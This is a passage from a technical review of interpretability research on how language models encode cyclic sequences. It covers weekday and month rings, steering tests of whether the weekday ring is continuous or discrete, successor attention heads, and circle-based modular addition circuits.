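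Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours shared directions. The total squared weight is about 10,000 if each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length one, but only 1,000 if all the words are projected onto 1,000 shared dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found that adding weight decay brought back clusters of related words that had weakened in a larger autoencoder.

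### From word pairs to predicting the next token

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so the proof for word embeddings doesn't automatically apply to them. In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) prove a related result for a simplified form of next-token prediction. They keep only the last layer and let the vectors for contexts and output tokens take any values within a limit on their total size.

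Suppose that "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" continues with Tuesday half the time, Wednesday 30% of the time and Thursday 20%, and that these probabilities shift forward a day whenever the starting day does. Du and colleagues prove that, at the lowest possible loss, the inner products between the seven weekday output vectors form a circulant matrix, as do those between the representations of the seven contexts.

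This doesn't prove that the days form a ring, because seven equidistant vectors also have a circulant matrix. The simplification also leaves out all the earlier layers, where most of the known rings are. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average pattern of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with how often words co-occur, which suggests how word statistics could shape those layers.

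### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory from cycles to other kinds of symmetry. They first reproduced the month result on text8, a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart on the main circle, close to the 30 degrees that even spacing would give.

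Their new example is harmony in 371 chorales by Bach. They treated each chord as a word and looked at the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposing a piece moves every chord up or down by the same interval, so the transpositions form a cycle of twelve, like the months. Inversion turns the intervals upside down and swaps major and minor chords. Together, these operations make up the dihedral group D12, the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided shape.

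Averaging all the entries that should be equal under this symmetry still accounted for 82% of the variation in the chord table. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles of the same size, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The predicted vectors matched the actual ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

The chords followed the circle of fifths (C, G, D, A and so on), in which each chord starts seven semitones above the one before, rather than the order of pitch. In Bach, chords a fifth apart often occur near each other, so a faster wave has the largest eigenvalue, as in the rearranged week above. The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

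Storan and colleagues also re-examined activations from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, in which other researchers had found stars and constellations arranged on a sphere. Word statistics from four astronomy guides produced a rougher version of this arrangement. Its average cosine similarity with the true positions in the sky was 0.55, compared with 0.92 in the model and 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. This is weaker evidence than the chords, because Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 books by checking whether co-occurrence followed distance in the sky. Still, it suggests that even a large model's map of the sky could come from patterns in text. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations is an empirical assumption.

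### Is a ring evidence of reasoning?

A ring alone is not evidence of reasoning, because word embeddings contain rings and can't reason. A ring in a language model shows that the model has learned a strong pattern in its training text, which we would expect whether or not it can count through the months.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model worked the answer out from context. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated several published probing experiments with fixed word vectors in place of a language model's activations. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name was enough to predict 50 to 59% of the variation in its coordinates. The original probes on Llama-2 did considerably better. But fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are separate for people who share a name, predicted the year in which a historical figure died as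 well as Llama-2-7B's activations did.

However, text statistics can supply a periodic pattern without putting it in a form that later layers could easily use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in every kind of model they examined. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text had these patterns. The researchers then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. A linear probe could read the last digit well from the transformer's vectors (85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect) but did no better than chance on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger. In the LSTM, the average vector for numbers ending in 3 differed from the average for those ending in 4, but the individual numbers were so spread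 out that the groups overlapped.

A model may still use a ring that comes from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues expect models to use such geometry, and Engels and colleagues found that changing the ring changes how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer calendar questions. GPT-2 also has the rings but can hardly answer such questions.

Rings can also form because a task needs them. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition using data in which no two numbers were correlated, and it still arranged the numbers in circles. The network got 94% of its answers right when they kept only the sine and cosine directions, and 3% when they removed only those directions. The researchers recommend checking whether an arrangement matches how often its items occur together, since a match suggests that the arrangement comes from word statistics. For weekdays and months, a match can't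 rule out a role for calculation, because their co-occurrence would produce the same ring either way. The check would be more informative for an order that appears only in the prompt, because the training text can't have supplied that ring.

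## Is the weekday ring a continuous scale or seven separate states?

The evidence so far favours seven separate states, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers have tested the question most thoroughly. On a continuous ring, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would mean something, such as midnight or an even chance of either day. If there are seven separate states, only the points for the days mean anything, and researchers drew the curve that connects them. A model could count with either kind of ring, because counting days needs only seven points. The difference matters more when researchers steer a model part of the way from one day to the next and want to interpret the result.

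### The case for a continuous ring

In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing between neighbours. To test whether anything could fill the gaps, the researchers gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane in which the plain weekday names vary most. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. We would expect these shifts if the ring encoded time, but the researchers didn't try phrases unrelated to time or check whether the model uses the shifts.

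They also moved Mistral's layer-5 activations to points across a disc with twice the ring's radius and recorded which day the model then ranked highest. The top-ranked day depended on the angle, which is consistent with both a continuous ring and separate states, because the top-ranked day is always one of seven.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues made a stronger case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 at the last token before the answer. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and joined the seven averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every point.

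They then built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the seven days, with an eighth category for all other tokens. They measured the gap between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√p_i − √q_i)²)

This is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The outputs also formed a loop, because when the model answers "Monday", most of the remaining probability goes to Sunday and Tuesday.

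If the two loops match, days that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Measuring the activation distances in a straight line instead of along the curve lowered the correlations to 0.89 and 0.53.

The 0.99 is weak evidence about what lies between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues included in-between points, but they took them from the fitted curves, not from anything the model produced. Two smooth loops through seven roughly evenly spaced points, in the same order, will match each other closely regardless of what the model does between those points.

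Their steering experiment does test activations between the days' averages. For each pair of days, they moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps, along the spline or in a straight line, and recorded the output at each step. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together received more probability than any single day.

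To put a number on this, they measured how far each output p was from the nearest point q on the output loop, using

−log Σ√(p_i q_i)

which is zero when p and q are the same. They added this up over the 50 steps, so a lower total means more natural outputs. The table gives the results for weekdays and months, and for two open chains.

| Concept | Distance correlation: curve | Distance correlation: straight line | Naturalness total: curve | Naturalness total: straight line |
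|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve clearly gives more sensible outputs than steering in a straight line. But "natural" here means close to the output loop, which is a spline through seven averages. An even split between Monday and Tuesday therefore counts as natural even if the model never produces one on its own. Steering along the curve also replaces only the 64 leading principal components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaces all of it, and this could account for part of the difference.

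The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with a straight path through activation space and letting an optimiser bend it until the outputs followed the output loop. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted ring better than a straight line does (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). So at layer 28, passing through the days in order seems to require something like the ring.

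Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that they could steer smoothly from one day's average to another's, and took this as evidence that the shape influences the model's behaviour. Neither group claims that the model's own activations fill the curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the work by Wurgaft and colleagues, describes seven clusters in a rough circle, to which the researchers fitted a path.

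### Steering from an early layer

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline in October 2026 but steered at layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the weekday, and measured the effect at the final full stop. They avoided arithmetic questions because these push the model to name a day. The seven weekday names receive 74% of the probability at the answer to an arithmetic question, but only 2% at the end of their sentences.

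Moving the activation equal distances around the ring changed the output by very different amounts. The output changed very little near each day and quickly between days, so a graph of the total change looks like a staircase with seven steps.

The researchers then directly measured how sensitive the layer-28 activation is to small changes in the layer-2 activation. They used the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the layer-28 activation changes as each number in the layer-2 activation changes. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is proportional to the typical size of the response to a small change in a random direction. A low norm means that small changes at layer 2 have little effect at layer 28.

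Researchers have found low sensitivity elsewhere in language models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's after the first layer. The output stayed nearly constant over a wide region and then changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. If the weekdays are separate states, each should have its own stable region.

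Gupta and colleagues computed the norm over the whole disc, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius, and found seven low points, one at each weekday. The low regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes. The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at the days themselves.

| Model | All directions (Frobenius norm) | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | A random direction unrelated to the ring |
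|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The large differences are all along the ring, where they mostly reflect the staircase pattern. The last column is more informative. In Llama and Mistral, even a nudge unrelated to weekdays has less effect when the activation is at a day, as expected if each day has its own stable region. But the difference is only 9% in Llama, and GPT-2 XL doesn't show it.

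The seven low points arise partly, but not entirely, because the vocabulary contains seven weekday names. Steering around the ring changes the logits of these names a great deal, even in sentences where the model is very unlikely to name a day. When the researchers set those logits to minus infinity, which gives the names zero probability, the effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most strongly weren't weekday names, and their output vectors weren't unusually similar to those of the weekdays.

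A harder problem is that nobody yet knows what causes stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model produces on real text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this. They also looked for text that would put an activation between two days.

### What could lie between two days?

If the ring is a continuous scale, positions between two weekdays would most obviously represent the time of day. The researchers gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", covering 22 hours of the clock and all seven days, and applied PCA to the activations at the weekday. The first component varied with the hour, while the second and third contained the weekday ring. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

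The small remainder behaved as Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours shifted towards the day before and late hours towards the day after. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If the ring worked as a seven-day clock, midnight would be about 26 degrees from the middle of each day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the days by similar amounts to the hours.

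A small shift could still matter if the model used it, so Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering. They took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour from the model's probabilities for hundreds of ways of writing a time. Moving the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that runs along the ring, and steered by the same distance along what remained. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while steering in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The model therefore uses information about the time of day in the weekday activation, but that information is not in the position around the ring.

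Points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. That would fit the earlier steering experiment well, since probability moved gradually from one day to its neighbour. The researchers wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied the pair of adverbs from "always/never" through "sometimes/sometimes" to "never/always". They read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

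As the prompt expressed less certainty about the day, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring. When the prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt gave one day as certain. Its angle stayed about as close to the nearest day as before. When the prompt made the second day more likely, most activations lined up with that day and moved outwards again. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

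At an even split, some activations lie near one day and some near the other. Averaging them would have been misleading, because the average falls between the two days, where there may be hardly any activations. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately.

But the groups for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. This is a weakness because a continuous ring makes most sense as a code for uncertainty between neighbours. Moving along the ring from Monday to Thursday would take the activation through Tuesday and Wednesday, which the prompt never mentioned.

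Wurgaft and colleagues found something comparable in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles roughly formed a cylinder. Steering around the circles for larger numbers still moved the output through the days in order, but with the probability spread more widely across the days. In that model too, uncertainty varied in a different direction from the one around the ring.

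Real text might also contain something that nobody thought to test. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and projected the rest onto it. At first, the gaps between days looked well filled. Activations typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their own day's average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

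Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text. The researchers replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven versions that differed only in the day. The seven activations kept nearly the same arrangement and orientation from one excerpt to another, but the whole arrangement shifted. All seven days might move one way after a news report and another way after a list of opening hours. When the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average activation from its seven activations, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters.

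This is the best evidence for separate states because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets sensitivity. But every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so the evidence can't rule out that other words fall between the days. Engels and colleagues found a "weekend" group in Mistral 7B that does fall between two days, though a single word in one gap looks more like an eighth state than a continuous scale.

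### Why the depth of steering matters

The smooth and the step-like results can both be right, because the two groups steered at different depths. At layer 28, few layers remain, so changing the activation changes the logits fairly directly. At layer 2, most of the network still has to process the changed activation, and can enlarge some differences and suppress others.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Let t be the position between Monday (t = 0) and Tuesday (t = 1), and suppose the logit for Tuesday exceeds the logit for Monday by 4(2t − 1). If we consider only these two days, the probability of Tuesday rises gently from 31% at t = 0.4 to 69% at t = 0.6. Now suppose that each of the 26 layers from layer 3 to layer 28 enlarges the logit difference by 10%. The difference becomes about 12 times as large, and the probability of Tuesday rises from less than 0.01% to more than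 99.99% over the same interval.

Gupta and colleagues tested the explanation on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 changed it smoothly. This comparison changes both the layer and the token, which is hard to avoid. At layer 2, the last token doesn't yet contain the answer. By layer 22, steering the weekday token no longer changes the answer, presumably because the model has already copied the information elsewhere.

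Another of their measurements isolates the effect of depth better, because they kept the steering at layer 2 and measured the response at every layer from 3 to 31. The contrast between the days and the gaps grew at later layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes the same tendency for activations in general, with the response to small changes getting flatter the further the measurement is from the change.

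Smooth outputs at layer 28 therefore show only that a researcher can get a blend of Monday and Tuesday by intervening shortly before the answer, not that the model uses the points between days in earlier layers. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they chose tasks in which the outputs are the concepts themselves, so the geometry shows up directly in the output. The staircase doesn't prove that the early representation is discrete either, because later layers could turn a continuous scale into steps, as in the example. The tests with times, uncertain prompts and real text are therefore stronger evidence than the staircase.

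The staircase may also depend partly on the spline. If the fitted curve does not pass through the points where true intermediate values would lie, the model could be sensitive there because the activation is unusual. Gupta and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that it would affect anyone who interprets a fitted curve.

The conclusion about weekdays covers only one concept, and that concept has just seven discrete values. Colours would be a fairer test because there are real shades between red and orange. A model could have separate states for the days and still represent hue as a continuous loop.

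## How does a model produce the next item in a sequence?

In many models, a single attention head can get from one weekday to the next. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that read "Monday" or "two" and raise the probability of "Tuesday" or "three". These heads appeared in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. The same heads also continue numbered lists, which have no cycle, so naming the next item doesn't always require a ring. It is less clear whether they use the ring for weekdays.

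### The test for a successor head

Once an attention head has selected which positions to read from, it multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix, the output-value (OV) matrix. Gould and colleagues test this second step directly from the model's weights, without giving the model a sentence. For "Monday", the test runs as follows:

1. Take the model's vector for the token "Monday" and pass it through the MLP of the first layer.
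2. Multiply the result by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it attended only to "Monday".
3. Multiply that by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.
4. Compare the logits of the seven days. The head passes if Tuesday has the highest.

A head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes the test, and a head that scores above one half counts as a successor head. The tokens are the numbers 1 to 200, the number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the letters, and the full and abbreviated names of days and months. The test includes the steps from Sunday to Monday and from December to January.

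This test is fairly lenient. About two-thirds of the listed items are plain numbers, so a head could qualify on numbers alone. It could also get six of the seven days right without handling the wrap-around from the last day to the first. Because the comparison covers only one sequence at a time, a head passes on "Monday" even if it raises an unrelated word more than "Tuesday".

Still, few heads come close to passing. In Pythia-1.4B, the model that Gould and colleagues studied most, the best head is in layer 12 and scores eight times as high as the next best. GPT-2 Large has no successor head, so a larger model doesn't always have one. The researchers also tested heads on Roman numerals, which they hadn't used to find them. The best heads scored well in all the Pythia models tested, which had at least a billion parameters, but the original Llama-7B did poorly. These models had probably seen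 plenty of Roman numerals in training, so this doesn't show that a head can continue an unfamiliar sequence.

Gould and colleagues tested whether the first MLP already produces the answer before the head acts. They decoded the model's top prediction right after that MLP in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and it was the next item in the sequence less than 1% of the time. The prediction was usually "morning" for "Sunday" and "time" for "first", which are common continuations in text.

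In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) extended this kind of weight-based test to 20 relations in six models. One relation links each year to the next. When they removed the heads that scored highest for it, accuracy on questions about the following year fell from 92% to 0%, while accuracy on other tasks fell only from 83% to 79%. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on the year questions at 87%. They removed up to 150 heads at a time in most models, so the result doesn't show that a single head can do the task alone. It does show that heads chosen by their weights were necessary for continuing the sequence of years, which is an open chain.

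### Features for the last digit

To find out which features the head uses, Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the first MLP's output in Pythia-1.4B. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature, as 3, 13 and 23 did. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit had the same most important feature. Applying the head to the feature for 3 raised the logits of numbers ending in 4.

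There are ten such features, f_0 to f_9, one for each remainder after division by 10. A linear probe trained only on numbers recovered similar directions and gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, such as "February" and "twelve" (both 2). The eight failures included "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday" and "Sunday".

The researchers then used the features to change an item's position. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", they computed

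MLP_0("fifth") − k f_5 + k f_7

where MLP_0 is the first MLP's output and k sets the size of the change. When they applied the successor head to the result, "eighth" had the highest logit among the words from "first" to "tenth". Counting only changes to a higher last digit, this arithmetic worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. It failed for days and letters. The head can therefore use last-digit features on some words that aren't numbers, but not on all the sequences it continues.

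Another experiment distinguishes the information a researcher can decode from the information the successor head uses. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps on the first MLP's output, one to keep an item's position in its sequence and the other to keep which sequence it belongs to. Adding the position part of "February" to the sequence part of "Monday" should give "Tuesday". A decoder identified the intended item for every held-out pair. It also identified "Wednesday" from the combination of "III" and "Monday", and the only Roman numerals that failed were I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters.

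The successor head did worse on the same combined vectors. It produced the next item for 90% of the held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. For example, a vector that decoded as "Wednesday" didn't lead the head to "Thursday". The head evidently depends on something in the original vectors that the decoder doesn't need.

### The bias against stepping backwards

Successor heads tend to raise the logits of items that come after the input more than those of items that come before it. If the input is "fifth", for example, "eighth" tends to get a higher logit than "second". Gould and colleagues call this a greater-than bias.

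The head's bias towards later items explains why using arithmetic to move an item backwards mostly failed. Changing March to January or February worked badly. In an attempt to turn 35 into 33, the last digit changed as intended, but the bias pushed the answer up by ten, from the thirties into the forties. This happened in two-thirds of the backward changes tried on the numbers 20 to 29.

The ten features show no strong bias of this kind, so the head must also be using other information about size or order. The features are therefore an incomplete explanation even for numbers, where they work best.

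*The Position Curse* (2026) reports a comparable asymmetry in a different task, where the model must find an item by its position in a list in the prompt. With 20 items, Qwen3.5's accuracy at finding the nth item from the end rose only from 5.8% to 16.1% as the model grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters. This result may be unrelated to successor heads, because counting back through an arbitrary list doesn't require knowing a fixed sequence.

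### What the head does in ordinary text

Gould and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B's successor head on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and checked whether the model's prediction got worse.

The head did several things. It continued sequences, such as "14- and" followed by "15". It helped write acronyms, so that "Microsoft Test Manager (" led to "MT". It also copied earlier words, and sometimes it made an item beyond the next one in the sequence more likely, as when "first" appears in the text and "third" comes next. In one version of the experiment, which replaced the head's output with its output on other text, continuing sequences accounted for 33% of the head's total benefit, acronyms and copying for 11% each, and the later items for 10%.

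In each of 64 separately collected passages with numbered or lettered lists, such as one where "(A)" had appeared and "B" came next, the successor head contributed more to the correct answer than any other head. This is good evidence that Pythia-1.4B uses the head for real lists, although removing a head's direct contribution doesn't show whether other parts of the model could replace it.

### The parts around the head

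A successor head can't continue a sequence unless other parts of the model detect that there is one. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for these parts. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts in which, for example, three people were born in February, March and April and the model had to name a fourth person's month. They also used parallel prompts with numerals and number words. They then removed parts of the model one at a time and kept those whose removal made its answers worse.

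The model used several of the same attention heads for sequences of numerals, number words and months. One in layer 4 links neighbouring items, but only if they are in order. Another in layer 7 passes this information to the end of the prompt. A successor head in layer 9 then attends to the last item shown. Removing the successor head cut performance, measured by how far the right answer's logit exceeded that of the last item shown, by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months.

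But removing the MLP in layer 9 cut performance by more than 90%. In most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after this MLP. Lan and colleagues conclude that the MLP is mainly responsible for finding the next item, and that the head may only strengthen the answer or serve as a backup. This doesn't contradict Gould and colleagues, because an MLP may still do most of this computation in practice even if a head could do it alone.

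Llama-2-7B has a similar successor head in layer 20. Removing it cut performance by 57% for numerals, 40% for number words and 27% for months.

### Heads chosen by their attention pattern

Successor heads are supposed to attend to the current item. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) tested whether this attention pattern alone is enough to identify them, using three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of its 64 expert networks. Each model received five consecutive items and had to produce the sixth.

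There were 118 such sequences: 94 of numbers between 1 and 99, 12 of months, 7 of days and 5 of words like "first". The accuracies below therefore mostly measure performance on numbers. Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the last item to itself and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, he did the same to ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

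| Model | Accuracy | Top head's attention to the last item | Points lost without the chosen heads | Points lost without random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 7% | 38 | 21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 98% | 81 | 58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | 95% | 2 | 21 ± 32 |

Pythia and OLMoE are about equally accurate, but their heads behave differently. Pythia's top head gives 91% of its attention to the token before the last item, and the selection formula picked it only because it gives little attention to anything else. OLMoE's top head has almost exactly the expected pattern, but removing it along with the other four has little effect. Removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowers OLMoE's score by 58 points and Pythia's by 28.

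OLMo's drop to zero is weak evidence that the five chosen heads have a special role in continuing sequences. All five are in the first layer, which processes the raw input, and removing random heads there also does great damage.

A head's attention pattern is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs that head. However, Xu didn't select heads by their OV matrices, so the study doesn't show that these models lack successor heads in the original sense. The importance of previous-token heads also fits the account by Lan and colleagues, since a model needs to compare neighbouring items to detect that they are in order. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses "successor-like" differently, for heads that attend to a neighbouring separator, without assuming that they increment anything.

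### Rotation, lookup or last digits?

A successor head could map Monday to Tuesday in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions. It could rotate the weekday ring by a seventh of a turn. It could store seven learned pairs, which a single matrix can do if the seven input vectors are linearly independent, as they easily can be in thousands of dimensions. Or it could use last-digit features, treating Monday as 1 and Tuesday as 2.

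| Mechanism | Wrap-around | Stepping backwards | Transfer between sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | As easy as any other step | As easy as stepping forwards, by the opposite rotation | Only between cycles of the same length |
| Learned pairs | Requires its own pair | Requires a separate set of pairs | None |
| Last-digit features | Fails for days and months | As easy as stepping forwards, by changing the digit the other way | Between any sequences with numbered positions |

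Transfer between sequences has had the most direct tests. Features found in numbers changed which month came next, which is hard to explain if the head only stores separate pairs. A rotation doesn't explain this well either, because one step is 30 degrees on the ring of months and 51.4 degrees on the ring of days, so a single matrix would need separate planes for the two cycles. Neither step matches the 36 degrees of a ring with ten positions. Last-digit features explain the transfer to months, but not how the head handles days and letters.

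Features for the last digit also can't explain wrap-around. December is month 12, so its last digit would lead to 3, and the head would favour March, the third month. Sunday is day 7 and would lead to 8, which isn't a day. The feature for 1 points to November instead of January, as we would expect if the head treats month 11 as another number ending in 1. A head that gets from December to January must therefore use something else for that step.

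A model may have trouble with wrap-around for other reasons too. Feucht and colleagues found that most of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on multi-step calendar questions spanning at most one cycle occurred when the count passed the end of the sequence. In that task, however, the model was adding numbers rather than naming the next item.

The bias against stepping backwards is evidence against a pure rotation. If the output vectors also formed an ideal ring, rotating Monday by one step would give Tuesday the highest logit, with Monday and Wednesday tied for second. Gould and colleagues instead found higher logits for later items, though their clearest example was "first" to "tenth", which has no cycle. The difficulty of moving March backwards suggests that months have some of the same bias, so the head seems to treat them partly as a line from low to high.

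Gould and colleagues also looked for features with other periods. A modulo-7 probe trained on numbers identified none of the seven days correctly, while the modulo-10 probe identified four. A modulo-12 probe identified eight of the twelve months, while the modulo-10 probe identified ten. These results make it unlikely that days and numbers share a modulo-7 representation. They don't rule out a ring specific to days, because a probe trained on numbers wouldn't be expected to detect one.

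The best explanation is probably that models use last-digit features for numbers and some months, and something else for days, letters and wrapping around from the last item to the first. For weekdays, this could be a rotation or seven learned pairs of consecutive days. Removing the weekday ring and then asking the model for the next day would help to decide between these two, but none of these studies did this.

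## Where has a network been shown to compute on a circle or curve?

The most complete evidence comes from small transformers trained only on modular addition. Researchers have found the circles in these networks, written a formula for how the networks use them, and removed everything outside the formula without making the answers less accurate. There is also good evidence that circles play a part in how pretrained models add ordinary numbers, but researchers have not yet found one step of the calculation.

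### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. At first the network only memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

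The trained network places each number n on several circles, at the points (cos wn, sin wn). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. To add a and b, the network has to add two angles, but it only has their coordinates. Two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

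The network then compares this point with the point for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

To add 4 and 5 modulo 7 on the weekday circle, we start with the points for 4, (−0.90, −0.43), and 5, (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives 0.90 × 0.22 − 0.43 × 0.97 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.43 × 0.22 + 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.97. The resulting point, (−0.22, 0.97), is the point for 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Comparing it with all seven points gives a score of 1 for 2, 0.62 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and negative scores for the rest.

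If 113 numbers were placed on one circle in their usual order, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, almost a tie. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, for example, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart, or about 45 degrees. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

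Nanda and colleagues checked this account at several points in the network. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%.

Ten directions in the MLP's activations carry the sine and cosine of the sum at each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The ten directions are therefore both sufficient and necessary for this network's answers, which is much stronger evidence that it computes on circles than a plot of a circle would be.

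The network also developed its circular method before it answered unseen pairs well. It built the method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while its loss on those pairs stayed flat. The loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformer designs trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave every position the same attention weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but they combined those circles differently.

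Zhong and colleagues call the method of adding angles the "clock". It requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which ordinary attention can do. A network with constant attention can't easily do this, and Zhong and colleagues found that it used another method, which they call the "pizza".

The pizza method starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

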